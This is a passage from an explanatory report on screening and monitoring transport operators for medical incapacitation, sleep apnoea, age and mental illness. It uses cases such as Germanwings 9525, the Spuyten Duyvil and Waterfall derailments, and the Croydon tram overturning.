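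The FAA study by DeJohn and colleagues reports a rate that looks quite different, at 0.058 medical events per 100,000 flight hours among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998. It counts only events in the air or around a flight, and it divides them by hours flown instead of by pilots. The count includes 11 impairments, in which the pilot could still do some of the work. Without them, the rate is 0.045 incapacitations per 100,000 hours.

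The two rates are closer than they look. An annual rate of 0.25%, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, is about 0.028 incapacitations per 100,000 hours of one pilot's life. An airliner carries at least two pilots, so it should have about 0.057 per 100,000 flight hours, not far above the 0.045 that the FAA researchers observed. Some of this agreement is luck, because two differences partly offset each other. Flying itself caused several of the American cases, such as the two crew members who passed out when their cabin lost pressure, which raised the observed rate, but pilots who wake up ill can stay at home, which lowered it.

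Later figures are no higher. A systematic review summarised by The At Work Partnership (2014) found four papers with comparable data, with rates between 0.019 and 0.046 in-flight incapacitations per 100,000 hours. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* cites a 2018 FAA study in which fewer than 0.1% of US airline pilots were incapacitated in flight from 1995 to 2015. The paper also gives a rate of 0.058 events per 100,000 hours for those years, but this is exactly the figure from the 2004 report, so it may not be a new measurement.

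All these counts depend on someone reporting the event. The FAA's registry holds more than 1,100 in-flight events, but its staff usually learn of a case from the agency's emergency network or from searching online newspapers. Collins, Gawron and Reinhart (2024) interviewed airline staff for *Medically Related Pilot Incapacitation Event Data Pathways for Safety Assurance* and found that every airline requires crews to report an incapacitation after landing. They also found signs that the information reaching the FAA is incomplete, and the agency's medical office cannot easily access it.

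Even accurate counts of incapacitations would not show whether medical examinations work. Every incapacitation that Evans and Radcliffe found happened to a pilot who had passed one. Screening may have kept other pilots from collapsing in the cockpit, but there is no comparable group of unscreened airline pilots to show how many. Pilots' own reports also matter, because the British authority judged 700 pilots temporarily unfit in 2004 after they or others notified it of an illness, injury or pregnancy.

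There is only weak evidence that doctors can identify which pilots will collapse. In nine of the 39 American incapacitations, the pilot's FAA file already recorded a similar problem. Three of the four pilots who died had a heart condition on file, but many pilots with the same history fly for years without trouble. Using data from 1995 to 2015, DeJohn, Mills and colleagues compared pilots with heart conditions who had a cardiac event in flight with those who did not. Pacemakers were more common among the pilots who had an event, but no other marker of heart health differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that heart conditions could not reliably identify who would be incapacitated. Werfelman reports another study that judged aeromedical screening "not effective at identifying clinically significant disease". A first epileptic seizure is even harder to predict, because no medical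 test can do so reliably.

### Sleep apnoea and the Spuyten Duyvil derailment

Sleep apnoea is a better candidate for screening than most causes of collapse because it is common, a sleep study can diagnose it, and treatment usually lets the operator keep working. In its obstructive form, the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes during the night, which lowers blood oxygen and breaks up sleep. Doctors grade its severity by how many times this happens per hour. The standard treatment, continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), holds the airway open with air blown through a mask.

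At 7:19 a.m. on 1 December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train carrying about 115 passengers derailed near Spuyten Duyvil in the Bronx, New York. Four people died and 61 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident brief *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014). The engineer had fallen asleep and did not slow down for a 30 mph limit. The NTSB attributed this to severe undiagnosed sleep apnoea, made worse by a recent change of shifts. It named the lack of any company policy or federal rule on screening for sleep disorders as a contributing cause.

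Investigators' records, as reported by Sleep Review, describe several signs that a screening doctor might have noticed. The engineer snored, was obese, with a body mass index of 34, and had just moved from late-night to early-morning shifts. The engineer also scored 12.4 out of 24 on the Epworth scale, a questionnaire about dozing off in everyday situations. Doctors usually regard a score above 10 as excessive sleepiness. This evaluation took place after the crash, when the engineer no longer had a reason to play down sleepiness and had some reason to report it. Snoring and obesity would have been harder to hide than sleepiness at an earlier screening.

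In a wider investigation of the railway, NTSB (2014) concluded that mandatory screening "could have prevented the accident". The FRA had not acted on two of the board's recommendations, and it had missed the deadline in a 2008 law for requiring railways to have fatigue management plans. The board was right to say "could", because a diagnosis would have helped only if the engineer had used the treatment, and it would not have reversed the change of shifts.

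The review *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine* reports that road drivers with apnoea are two to three times as likely to crash as other drivers, and that CPAP reduces the excess risk. Patients seen in clinics may be sleepier than other people with apnoea, though. *Sleep deficiency and motor vehicle crash risk in the general population*, which followed people after a sleep study, found a smaller effect. After adjustment for reported sleepiness, the odds of a crash rose by 13% for every ten extra breathing interruptions per hour. At that rate, a driver with 30 interruptions an hour, the usual threshold for severe apnoea, has odds about 1.4 times those of a driver with none.

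The benefit of screening depends on how much sleep apnoea raises crash risk. Studies of American commercial drivers put diagnosed apnoea at 7% to 8% and possible undiagnosed apnoea at another 6%. If that 6% crash 2.5 times as often as everyone else, they would have 15 of every 109 crashes, nine more than they would without the disorder. Finding and fully treating all of them would therefore prevent about 8% of crashes. With a relative risk of 1.4, it would prevent between 2% and 3%. The 6% figure may well be too low, in which case the gain could be larger. Bonsignore (2017), in *Sleep apnea and its role in transportation safety*, puts the undiagnosed share of all cases at about 80%.

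Apnoea is not the only reason drivers are sleepy. *Sleep Apnea, Sleep Debt and Daytime Sleepiness* (Garbarino, Durando and colleagues, 2016) found that apnoea and lack of sleep were each independently associated with accidents among lorry drivers. The study measured everything at one point in time, so it could not show which came first. But a driver who sleeps five hours a night will still be tired even if a mask treats their apnoea.

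### Why operators keep quiet

Asking drivers whether they feel sleepy is the cheapest way to screen for apnoea, but it misses many cases even when every driver answers honestly, because only about half of patients report sleepiness, according to Bonsignore. *Obstructive Sleep Apnea Syndrome in Heavy Truck Drivers*, a study from Portugal, suggests that drivers also under-report symptoms because they worry about losing work, and notes that they report more when they can do so anonymously.

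A sleep apnoea diagnosis can affect more than a driver's job. Japan's transport ministry strongly recommends apnoea screening for commercial drivers. *Changes in Attitudes of Life Insurance Companies Towards Patients with Sleep Apnea* describes a Japanese lorry driver who was refused the life insurance required for a mortgage. Other drivers who hear of such a case will hesitate to report that they snore.

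A medical certificate also cannot ensure that an operator keeps taking the treatment it depends on. The Airbus captain who had a stroke while landing had a known irregular heartbeat that medicines had controlled, but the captain had decided to stop taking them. A yearly examination would detect this only if the captain admitted it or the heartbeat was irregular that day.

Companies can make it easier for drivers to report symptoms by keeping them on full pay while they wait for a sleep study and promising that they can return to work once treatment is effective. They can also rely less on self-reporting by using body mass index, blood pressure and a history of snoring to decide who needs the study. Screening will still miss some cases because people can have apnoea without symptoms.

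### The dispute over pilots' age

An age limit is a crude form of screening. It requires no examination and is hard to cheat, but it treats everyone of the same age as equally risky. ICAO's rules bar airline pilots from flying internationally after 65, and many countries apply the same limit to domestic flights. In the European Union, according to EASA, the limit is 60 for pilots who fly commercially alone and 65 for those who fly in a crew.

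In 2025 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents about 350 airlines, asked ICAO to raise the international age limit for commercial pilots to 67. The main safeguard, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global airlines group proposes international pilot retirement at 67* (2025), was that if one pilot was over 65, the other would have to be younger. IATA argued that raising the limit from 60 to 65 in 2006 had caused no increase in problems. Skores's *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age* reports that IATA also pointed out that Australia, New Zealand and Canada have no maximum age.

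ICAO's member states did not adopt the proposal at their assembly that autumn. Jordaan, in *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)*, records that they found the medical science "inconclusive" and backed more data collection and stronger medical systems that could support a higher limit safely. The next assembly is in 2028. ALPA, the US pilots' union, said in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) that ICAO had confirmed that the science does not support an increase. IATA stressed the broad support for studying one. FTN News' *Proposal to increase commercial pilot retirement age from 65 to 67* reports that the United States was among the countries that declined to back the change. In August 2026 the American limit was still 65, and a bill to raise it to 67 was before Congress. If the United States raised its limit alone, its oldest pilots could not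 fly to many other countries.

ICAO (2025) surveyed all 193 member states for evidence to settle the question of pilot age limits. Seventy replied, but many gave no usable figures. Some could not link incidents to a pilot's age, and others were not allowed to share their data. For international flights with more than one pilot, 59 states reported an age limit of 65 and three reported no limit. ICAO concluded that the data were too limited to support a decision either way.

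Business Jet Traveler's *Does a Pilot's Age Matter?* (2026) examined 18 accidents from 1987 to 2023 in which illness, alcohol or drugs had incapacitated the lone pilot of a business aircraft, and reported no correlation with age. Five of the 18 pilots were 68 or older. The article acknowledges that nobody knows how many active pilots are that old. If they do less than 28% of single-pilot business flying, as seems likely, the accidents suggest that older pilots are at higher risk, although so few cases could mislead in either direction.

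The medical case for an age limit depends on which studies one trusts. A 1970s study of insurance claims by pilots who had lost their licences estimated that serious in-flight incapacitation was about 17 times as likely at ages 55 to 59 as at 30 to 34. The 2014 systematic review found that in-flight incapacitation rises much more slowly with age than medical incapacitation in general, perhaps because examinations and early retirement remove many of the sickest pilots before they can become incapacitated in flight.

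An age limit of 65 for two-pilot crews is hard to justify by the risk of sudden collapse alone. In the British data, the average risk for male pilots in their sixties was 1.2% a year, above the level at which the 1% rule would ground an individual. There were so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%. Even at 2.5%, the updated formula gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents an hour, just inside the target, if the other pilot takes over successfully 99 times in 100. Counting the other pilot's own risk as well would bring the total to about the target.

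The formula does not cover slower thinking, which may be the better argument for an age limit. Some of the states that replied to ICAO considered impaired cognition and longer reaction times a bigger risk in older pilots than physical disease. These changes vary greatly between people, and a pilot may not notice them. They also show up in simulators, where airlines already test pilots, so regulators could measure them directly instead of inferring them from age. In an ICAO working paper, Canada and several other states ask members to consider which safeguards would keep flying safe with a higher age limit or none. ICAO describes individual risk assessment as "where we want to be, but not there yet".

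### When screening is justified

Screening takes away some people's work to protect others, so a regulator should be able to show that the risk is serious, that the test predicts it, that no milder measure would be enough, and that anyone who fails can appeal through a fair process.

Prediction is usually the hardest of these to show, because collapse is rare. Suppose a hypothetical test screens 10,000 pilots, 25 of whom will be incapacitated in the coming year. It correctly flags 80% of those 25 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These accuracies are invented, and are better than most heart tests could achieve. The test flags 20 pilots who will collapse and 499 who will not. The flagged group has a yearly risk of nearly 4%, so all 519 are unfit for a two-pilot crew under the 1% rule. Grounding them all would put about 25 healthy pilots out of work for each collapse it prevented.

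A positive result should therefore normally lead to a more precise test, not straight to a refusal. Screening also works better in groups where the illness is common. In a group whose risk is 1.2%, the same test would exclude about five healthy pilots for each collapse prevented, instead of 25. Evans and Radcliffe recommend concentrating surveillance for heart disease and stroke on pilots over 50, and giving younger pilots advice that may keep them healthy later.

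The job determines whether a measure milder than removal from duty is enough. An airline pilot with a moderate risk of sudden illness can fly with a second pilot, but for a lorry driver who works alone, the choice may be between treatment and different work. For sleep apnoea, treatment is the milder measure. An employer that dismisses drivers when they are diagnosed forgoes that option and encourages other drivers to hide their symptoms.

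An appeal is fair only if new evidence can change the result. A driver with apnoea can show that treatment is working, and a pilot with a heart condition can ask another cardiologist to review the tests. A pilot who has just turned 65 has no evidence to submit, because the limit depends only on age. Regulators could let pilots over the limit qualify through extra medical and simulator tests, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a pass.

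## Mental illness, concealment and deliberate crashes

Medical screening mostly looks for illnesses that stop an operator from working. Severe mental illness can instead leave a pilot able to fly but intent on crashing. The 1% rule depends on a second pilot, who may be unable to prevent such a crash. These crashes are extremely rare, and most people with depression never try to harm anyone. But pilots who fear for their careers may hide an illness from medical examiners. Regulators therefore have to judge whether a stricter rule would remove ill pilots from the cockpit or only lead more of them to hide their illness.

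### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The fullest account is the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016).

The co-pilot received his first medical certificate in April 2008, at age 20. He had just passed the selection process at Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company. Lufthansa assessed applicants' personalities as well as their skills, and accepted 384 of 6,530 that year. That August he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts, and in November he interrupted his training. Lufthansa's medical centre refused to renew his certificate the following spring. In July 2009 his psychiatrist reported that he had fully recovered, and the centre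 issued a certificate with a waiver, which would become invalid if the depression returned.

The waiver did not require him to see a psychiatrist again or to be examined more often. Over the next five years, the centre's doctors regularly renewed his certificate. They all knew his history, judged his mental state by talking to him and watching his behaviour, and saw nothing that worried them. German rules at the time let the centre decide the case without referring it to the national aviation authority. BEA called this a missed opportunity but accepted that an independent review might have reached the same decision. The FAA first refused him a private pilot's medical certificate, then issued one in 2010.

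He passed his last examination in July 2014. In December he began seeing doctors about poor sleep and problems with his vision, for which eye specialists found no physical cause. In February 2015 a private doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder, and a psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. On 10 March the private doctor suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and referred him for hospital treatment. Two days later the same doctor gave him a sick note for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. The pilot never sent the note to the airline, and none of the doctors told any authority. He flew on 35 days between the start of December and the crash, and no colleague reported a concern.

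Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with psychotic depression. They could not make a firm diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed.

On the outbound flight that morning, the captain left the cockpit for about four and a half minutes. While alone, the co-pilot repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value available. The aircraft was already descending normally, and the settings did not change its path in the autopilot mode in use. French controllers could not see the settings because their screens did not yet show the altitude a pilot had selected. The final report says that this "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". BEA's summary, *Organisation of the Safety Investigation*, states outright that he had practised the settings.

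On the return flight, the captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot set the target altitude to 100 feet again, and this time the aircraft began to descend from 38,000 feet. He increased the speed and did not respond to controllers, the intercom or knocking on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began.

### How the cockpit door defeated the second pilot

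After the attacks of 11 September 2001, international rules required large airliners to have cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. The rules also took into account that pilots might collapse inside. On this A320, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. If nobody inside responded within 15 seconds, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot inside could move a switch to "lock", which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this indefinitely.

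The captain could therefore have entered the cockpit if the colleague inside had been unconscious, but a conscious colleague could keep the captain out. Once the door had closed, the captain had almost no chance of recovering the aircraft, far below the 99 in 100 chance on which the 1% rule is based.

A locked door can also protect an aircraft from one of its own pilots. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain flying from New York to Las Vegas began to talk incoherently and then walked out of the cockpit. The first officer had a flight attendant bring in an off-duty captain on board. When the original captain tried to get back in, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely. BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys for the pilots and a door behind the toilet, so that pilots could use it without leaving the secure area. It concluded that these changes would either weaken protection against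 hijackers or add cost for little security benefit. Because it considered hijacking the greater threat, it did not recommend a new design.

A second pilot who can reach the controls cannot always prevent a crash. BEA found 12 earlier accidents and incidents since 1980 in which a crew member's mental state affected safety or investigators could not rule out a deliberate act. Seven were fatal, killing 425 people. In three of them, the other pilot was in the cockpit or got back into it but could not save the aircraft. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the controls forward 164 feet above the ground, and the co-pilot could not pull them back. By contrast, in a 2013 crash in Namibia that killed 33 people, the captain was alone in the cockpit, as the co-pilot was in the Germanwings crash. The recorder picked up repeated knocking while the autopilot took the aircraft down.

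### Why testing every pilot would not have solved it

BEA argued that a mental illness that could lead to a deliberate crash needs a much stricter limit than 1% a year. Without the factor of 100 for the second pilot, ICAO's calculation gives 0.01%. Even that may be too loose, because it keeps the factor of 10 for the critical period even though a pilot can start a deliberate crash in cruise. Removing that factor as well lowers the limit to 0.001%, or one pilot in 100,000 each year.

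A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to find that pilot. Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 pilots, one of whom will attempt a deliberate crash in the coming year. The test is 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of pilots who will attempt a crash and clears 99% of those who will not. These numbers are invented, and no real test is likely to be nearly that good. It would almost certainly flag the dangerous pilot, but it would also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 people. The chance that a flagged pilot is the dangerous one is

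0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 999.99) = 0.00099, or about 1 in 1,000.

Although some people might accept 1,000 interrupted careers to save 150 lives, the regulator would have to repeat the test every year. If its errors were random from year to year, about a quarter of all healthy pilots would fail at least once in a 30-year career. A second, equally accurate test would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about ten, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. A pilot who hides symptoms from one psychologist will probably hide them from another.

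Yearly examinations can also miss illnesses that begin between them. The Germanwings co-pilot fell ill about five months after his last examination and crashed the aircraft before the next one was due. An illness that lasts four months has only a one in three chance of overlapping with a yearly examination, so even a perfect test for current illness would usually miss it.

The specialists BEA consulted raised similar objections. They generally agreed that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis, that some disorders leave no trace between episodes, and that patients can pretend to be well. Most expected routine psychiatric evaluations to keep healthy pilots off work while they waited for pointless checks. According to BEA's summary, they thought in-depth testing of all pilots would be "neither productive nor cost effective".

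BEA instead recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, such as medical certificates that expire sooner or a psychiatric evaluation at each renewal. If 1,000 of the 100,000 pilots have such a history and the dangerous pilot is one of them, giving the same test to just those 1,000 would flag only about ten others. BEA thought that closer follow-up could probably bring the risk within the 1% rule, but had no evidence that follow-up could reduce it to 0.01%. Follow-up also cannot help with pilots whose illness is new or who have kept it secret.

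### Why pilots hide illness

Strict rules remove pilots who admit that they are ill or whose illness a doctor notices, but they also give other pilots who are ill a reason to hide it. The Germanwings co-pilot had to pay €60,000 towards his training and had borrowed about €41,000 of it. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, and he had nothing to replace his future income. In December 2014 he wrote in an email that the waiver was making it hard to buy more cover. The waiver was meant to protect passengers if he relapsed, but it therefore also increased the amount he could lose by reporting a relapse.

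Nobody knows how much this influenced him. BEA also pointed to his ambition to fly and to the illness itself, which may have left him unable to judge his own condition, a problem better insurance would not have solved.

Some of the best-known figures on concealment come from an American company that advises pilots on medical matters. Between 1992 and 1997, it took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised antidepressants, which the FAA did not then allow pilots to take while flying. About 60% said they would refuse the medicine and keep flying, 15% said they would take it and fly without telling the FAA, and 25% planned to take sick leave and get treatment. The callers were not a random sample, since they had contacted the company with questions about their certificates, and they reported only their intentions. The rules have also changed since, so the percentages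 may not apply to depressed pilots today.

In a 2003 study, researchers found traces of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, in 61 pilots who had died in US civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven had reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and only three had reported taking an SSRI. This is good evidence of concealment, but it does not show how common concealment was among living pilots, or that depression or SSRIs caused any of the crashes.

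The callers' answers also suggest how many pilots would have to come forward for a more lenient rule to be safer than the ban. If all 1,200 had done as they said, the ban would have taken 300 off duty and left 900 flying without supervision. Suppose a new rule lets all of them fly if they accept treatment and monitoring, and that monitoring halves the danger each one poses. The new rule is then safer than the ban if more than half of them come forward. If monitoring cuts the danger by 80%, fewer than a third need to. The argument for leniency therefore depends on how many more pilots would disclose an illness and how well supervision works, both of which regulators could try to measure.

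More recent American figures suggest that pilots can often keep working after disclosing a mental health problem, though the process can be slow and costly. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) reports that an expert panel convened by the FAA found that about 20% of pilots and controllers who report a mental health problem are initially disqualified. Approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year. A pilot with a mild problem may reasonably decide that seeing a therapist is not worth the risk.

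### Making disclosure less costly

Letting pilots take approved antidepressants removes one reason to hide depression. Australia began allowing this in 1987. A later study compared 481 Australian certificate holders who took antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group. Those taking antidepressants had 18 accidents and the others had 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few accidents, the true rate among those taking antidepressants could be anything from 40% lower to more than twice as high as in the matched group. Deliberate crashes are also far too rare for a study of this size to measure their risk.

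Countries that allow pilots to fly while taking antidepressants set different conditions. In 2016, British regulators could let a pilot who had been free of symptoms for at least four weeks return after a flight test, but only with a second pilot. The FAA required six months of stable treatment on one of four SSRIs and excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. By March 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot had both psychosis and suicidal thoughts in his records, at least as a suspected diagnosis, so a similar programme in Germany would have given him little reason to disclose his illness. In France, no medical examiner had ever certified a pilot who declared taking antidepressants.

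Peer support lets pilots talk in confidence to a trained volunteer, usually another pilot, who cannot take away their certificate. The volunteer suggests professional help and supports the pilot's return to work. Some programmes also take calls from colleagues and relatives. Germany's Mayday Foundation has about 300 volunteers and helps 300 to 400 pilots a year. The Germanwings co-pilot had access to it, but BEA found no record that he used it. BEA also could not measure how well such programmes work, partly because they are confidential. They are probably most useful for grief, stress and milder depression, which pilots can recognise in themselves, and less useful for psychosis.

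Protecting pilots' income could make them more willing to report an illness, even one that rules out flying. EDF, the French electricity company, offers unfit nuclear plant workers another job at the same pay, and its doctors told BEA that workers feel free to report illness. At the French railway SNCF, an unfit driver can lose income by moving to another job, and staff there were rather worried about medical assessments. These are only impressions from people at two companies, but they are consistent with the difference in pay protection. For airline pilots, a group insurance policy that covers everyone regardless of medical history would avoid the problem the co-pilot described, because the insurer could not turn away the pilots most likely to need it.

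### When a doctor should break confidentiality

Antidepressant programmes, peer support and insurance all work mainly by encouraging pilots to seek help. A doctor's duty to report does not depend on the pilot's cooperation in the same way, so it is attractive when illness has impaired a pilot's judgement. In 2016, the BEA found that rules on such reporting differed widely between countries.

| Country | What a treating doctor may or must do |
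|---|---|
| Germany | May disclose to avert an imminent danger that clearly outweighs the patient's interest; unlawful disclosure can bring up to a year in prison |
| France | May disclose a serious and imminent risk to others after trying every other solution |
| United Kingdom | Has an ethical duty, but no legal one, to disclose if the risk to others is serious enough |
| Canada | Must report a pilot whose condition is likely to endanger aviation; the law protects doctors who report in good faith |
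| Israel | Must report a pilot whose condition could endanger the pilot or others, and tell the pilot about the report |
| Norway | Should encourage an unfit pilot to hand in the licence, and must notify the authorities if the condition is likely to last |

The case for confidentiality is that people seek treatment and describe their symptoms honestly only if they trust their doctor. A pilot who expects to be reported may lie about symptoms, hide his or her occupation or avoid doctors altogether. The Germanwings co-pilot saw several doctors in the four months before the crash, but he might have seen none of them if he had expected them to report him. Pilots who would never harm anyone might also go without treatment.

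The case for disclosure is that passengers have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves from it. Before the crash, the co-pilot's doctors knew he was seriously ill, but his employer and the aviation authority did not. German law might have allowed the doctors to report him, but it did not define "imminent danger", and a doctor who misjudged it could face prosecution. The BEA surveyed doctors and found that such uncertainty leads them to wait for an obvious threat. The co-pilot's doctors had signed him off work and probably assumed he would stay at home.

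The disagreement is largely about how many pilots a duty to report would deter from seeking treatment and how many dangerous pilots it would identify. Canada, Israel and Norway have such a duty and could provide evidence, but BEA gave no comparison of their results with those of countries without one. A duty limited to suspected psychosis or suicidal intent would probably deter fewer pilots than one covering every prescription for depression. Doctors could also send pilots' sick notes directly to the airline without naming the illness. In this case, that would probably have kept the co-pilot off the flight while revealing very little about his health.

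BEA asked the World Health Organization and the European Commission for clear rules that would require doctors to report serious risks to public safety and protect doctors who do so. It asked German authorities to define imminent danger without waiting for European action. It also warned that carrying out only some of its 11 recommendations could be counterproductive. For example, a duty to report without protection for pilots' incomes could make pilots more reluctant to see a doctor.

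### What Europe and the United States have changed

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In July 2015 an EASA task force called for psychological evaluation of all airline pilots before they enter service, random drug and alcohol testing, better training for medical examiners and support programmes for pilots. It also proposed a European medical database to make it harder for pilots to conceal their history. A 2018 EU regulation requires airlines to have new pilots assessed psychologically and to give pilots access to a support programme. The assessment alone might not have stopped the co-pilot, who passed Lufthansa's selection before he first became depressed, and he apparently did not use a similar support programme that was already available to him.

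In the United States, the issue drew new attention in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown. On 24 September 2026, the Senate unanimously passed two aviation mental health bills, according to Reuters. *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) describes both. The John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act would speed up the FAA's medical approvals, increase funding for its medical office and carry out recommendations from an FAA advisory committee. The Aviation Medication Transparency Act would make the FAA publish a clear list of the medicines that pilots and controllers can use safely. Faster approvals would mostly help people with common, treatable conditions, who have the most to gain from coming forward early.

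The House of Representatives passed its own version of the mental health bill in September 2025. It would give the FAA two years to revise its rules to encourage disclosure (Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, *House passes pilot mental health bill*). The Senate version allows 18 months (Skeete, *John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act*). Both chambers must agree on the same text before a bill can go to the president (AVweb, *What Happens Next After Passage of Mental Health in Aviation Bill*). Neither Senate bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

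## Detecting impairment while the operator is at work

Screening cannot detect an operator who dozes off or falls ill between examinations, so a company also has to monitor operators during the journey. Every monitoring device measures fitness to drive indirectly, through something that usually goes with it, such as pedal pressure or eyelid position, and so misses an unfit operator who still produces the expected signal.

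### Dead-man's pedals

A dead-man's pedal applies a train's brakes when the driver stops pressing it, so it protects passengers only if a driver who collapses also releases the pedal.

On 31 January 2003, a train with 47 passengers left Waterfall, near Sydney, and accelerated at full power towards a curve with a 60 km/h limit. It overturned at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official report, an existing medical condition very probably incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left the station. The deadman pedal should then have stopped the train, but the weight of the driver's legs could have held it down.

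The railway had known of this weakness for 14 years. In 1988 an instructor wrote in a memo that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, then calculated in 1991 that only a driver heavier than 115 kg could hold the pedal down this way. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Staff wrote many letters and risk studies about the pedal, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had made it safer.

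After the crash, investigators asked three police officers of the driver's height and weight to act unconscious in a simulator, and repeated some of the tests on a real train. A person heavier than 110 kg with both feet forward held the pedal down without trying. Someone of the driver's weight could hold it down with one foot if their legs were crossed. The pedals on this train and five others took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. Drivers' daily tests checked only the pedal's basic operation.

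Some drivers also bypassed the pedal by wedging a flag stick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 of the other cars they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the equipment, which gave them a reason to bypass it. A stiffer pedal would have made the strain worse. The force needed to hold the pedal down has to be low enough for a small driver to sustain for hours but too high for a large driver's limp legs to supply, and there may be no force that meets both conditions.

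The other safeguard at Waterfall was a guard, who could apply the emergency brake. Guards were not trained to recognise and stop a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

On 9 November 2016, a tram carrying 69 passengers entered a 20 km/h curve at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven people. It had just run through tunnels where the driver had almost nothing to do for 49 seconds. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), concludes that the driver most likely lost awareness of the task and possibly fell into a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting seconds, so any loss of consciousness was probably brief.

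Croydon's trams have a hand control that the driver must press down. If the driver releases it, a warning sounds for four seconds and then the brakes apply. The device on the tram involved in the accident worked when investigators tested it, so the driver must have kept pressing. Under a maintenance standard introduced after the accident, the control needs a force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons (the weight of roughly 560 to 870 grams), which a resting arm can supply.

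The Waterfall pedal did not work as its designers intended. The Croydon control did, but it was designed to detect a driver who falls away from the controls, not one who stays in position but stops paying attention. RAIB notes that most trams and trains in the world had the same limitation. In the Spuyten Duyvil derailment of 2013, the device was also working, and the engineer was asleep. In Manchester in 2019, a tram whose driver had lost awareness ran through a platform and past a stop signal into the path of another tram, whose driver managed to stop. RAIB (2020) found that the driver's safety device had not detected the first driver's lapse.

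### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device, such as the alerter in American locomotives, requires an action instead of steady pressure, so a limp body cannot satisfy it. In modern versions, the time between the driver's last action and automatic braking is shorter at higher speeds.

Sydney's suburban trains had no vigilance device in 2003. The Waterfall driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the signal that investigators used to mark the end of the run. A study for the official inquiry concluded that the vigilance device on some of the railway's other trains would have slowed this train below the speed at which it would overturn.

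Only the most modern devices could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds, so the margin was small. The NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than that, and that a vigilance device therefore could not fully replace the pedal. At Sandilands, a device with a 60-second cycle might not have braked before the curve if the driver last moved the controls at the start of the 49-second stretch.

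A device with a shorter cycle would react sooner but require more responses. If it required one every 20 seconds, it could interrupt a driver up to 1,260 times in seven hours. Drivers who respond that often may start responding by habit, even when half asleep.

### Ships' bridge alarms

A ship's bridge alarm works the same way, but over minutes instead of seconds. The officer on watch must respond at set intervals. If the officer does not respond, an alarm sounds on the bridge and then elsewhere on the ship, so that someone else comes to check.

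Early on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* missed a turn in the Trondheim fjord in Norway and ran ashore at about 16 knots, a few metres from a house. The officer on watch had fallen asleep. Inspectors confirmed that the bridge alarm had been off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The captain had not switched it on at departure. Levold (2026), in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel*, reports that the captain also took the key when going off watch at midnight, so nobody else could activate it.

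In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain describes forgetting the alarm while dealing with a problem with the ship's cargo and draught. In August 2026 a Norwegian court gave the captain a 30-day suspended sentence over the grounding, finding the captain inattentive but not deliberately careless. Prosecutors also charged the officer, who denied negligence.

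It is less certain that the alarm would have prevented the grounding. Norway's maritime authority said the accident might never have happened with the alarm on. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain's lawyer argued that it might have happened anyway because of the ship's speed. At 16 knots a ship covers about 500 metres a minute, so it would travel nearly 5 km before an alarm set to wait ten minutes for a response made a sound, or 1.5 km if the wait were three minutes. Whether the alarm would have sounded in time therefore depends on its setting and on where the ship was when the officer fell asleep.

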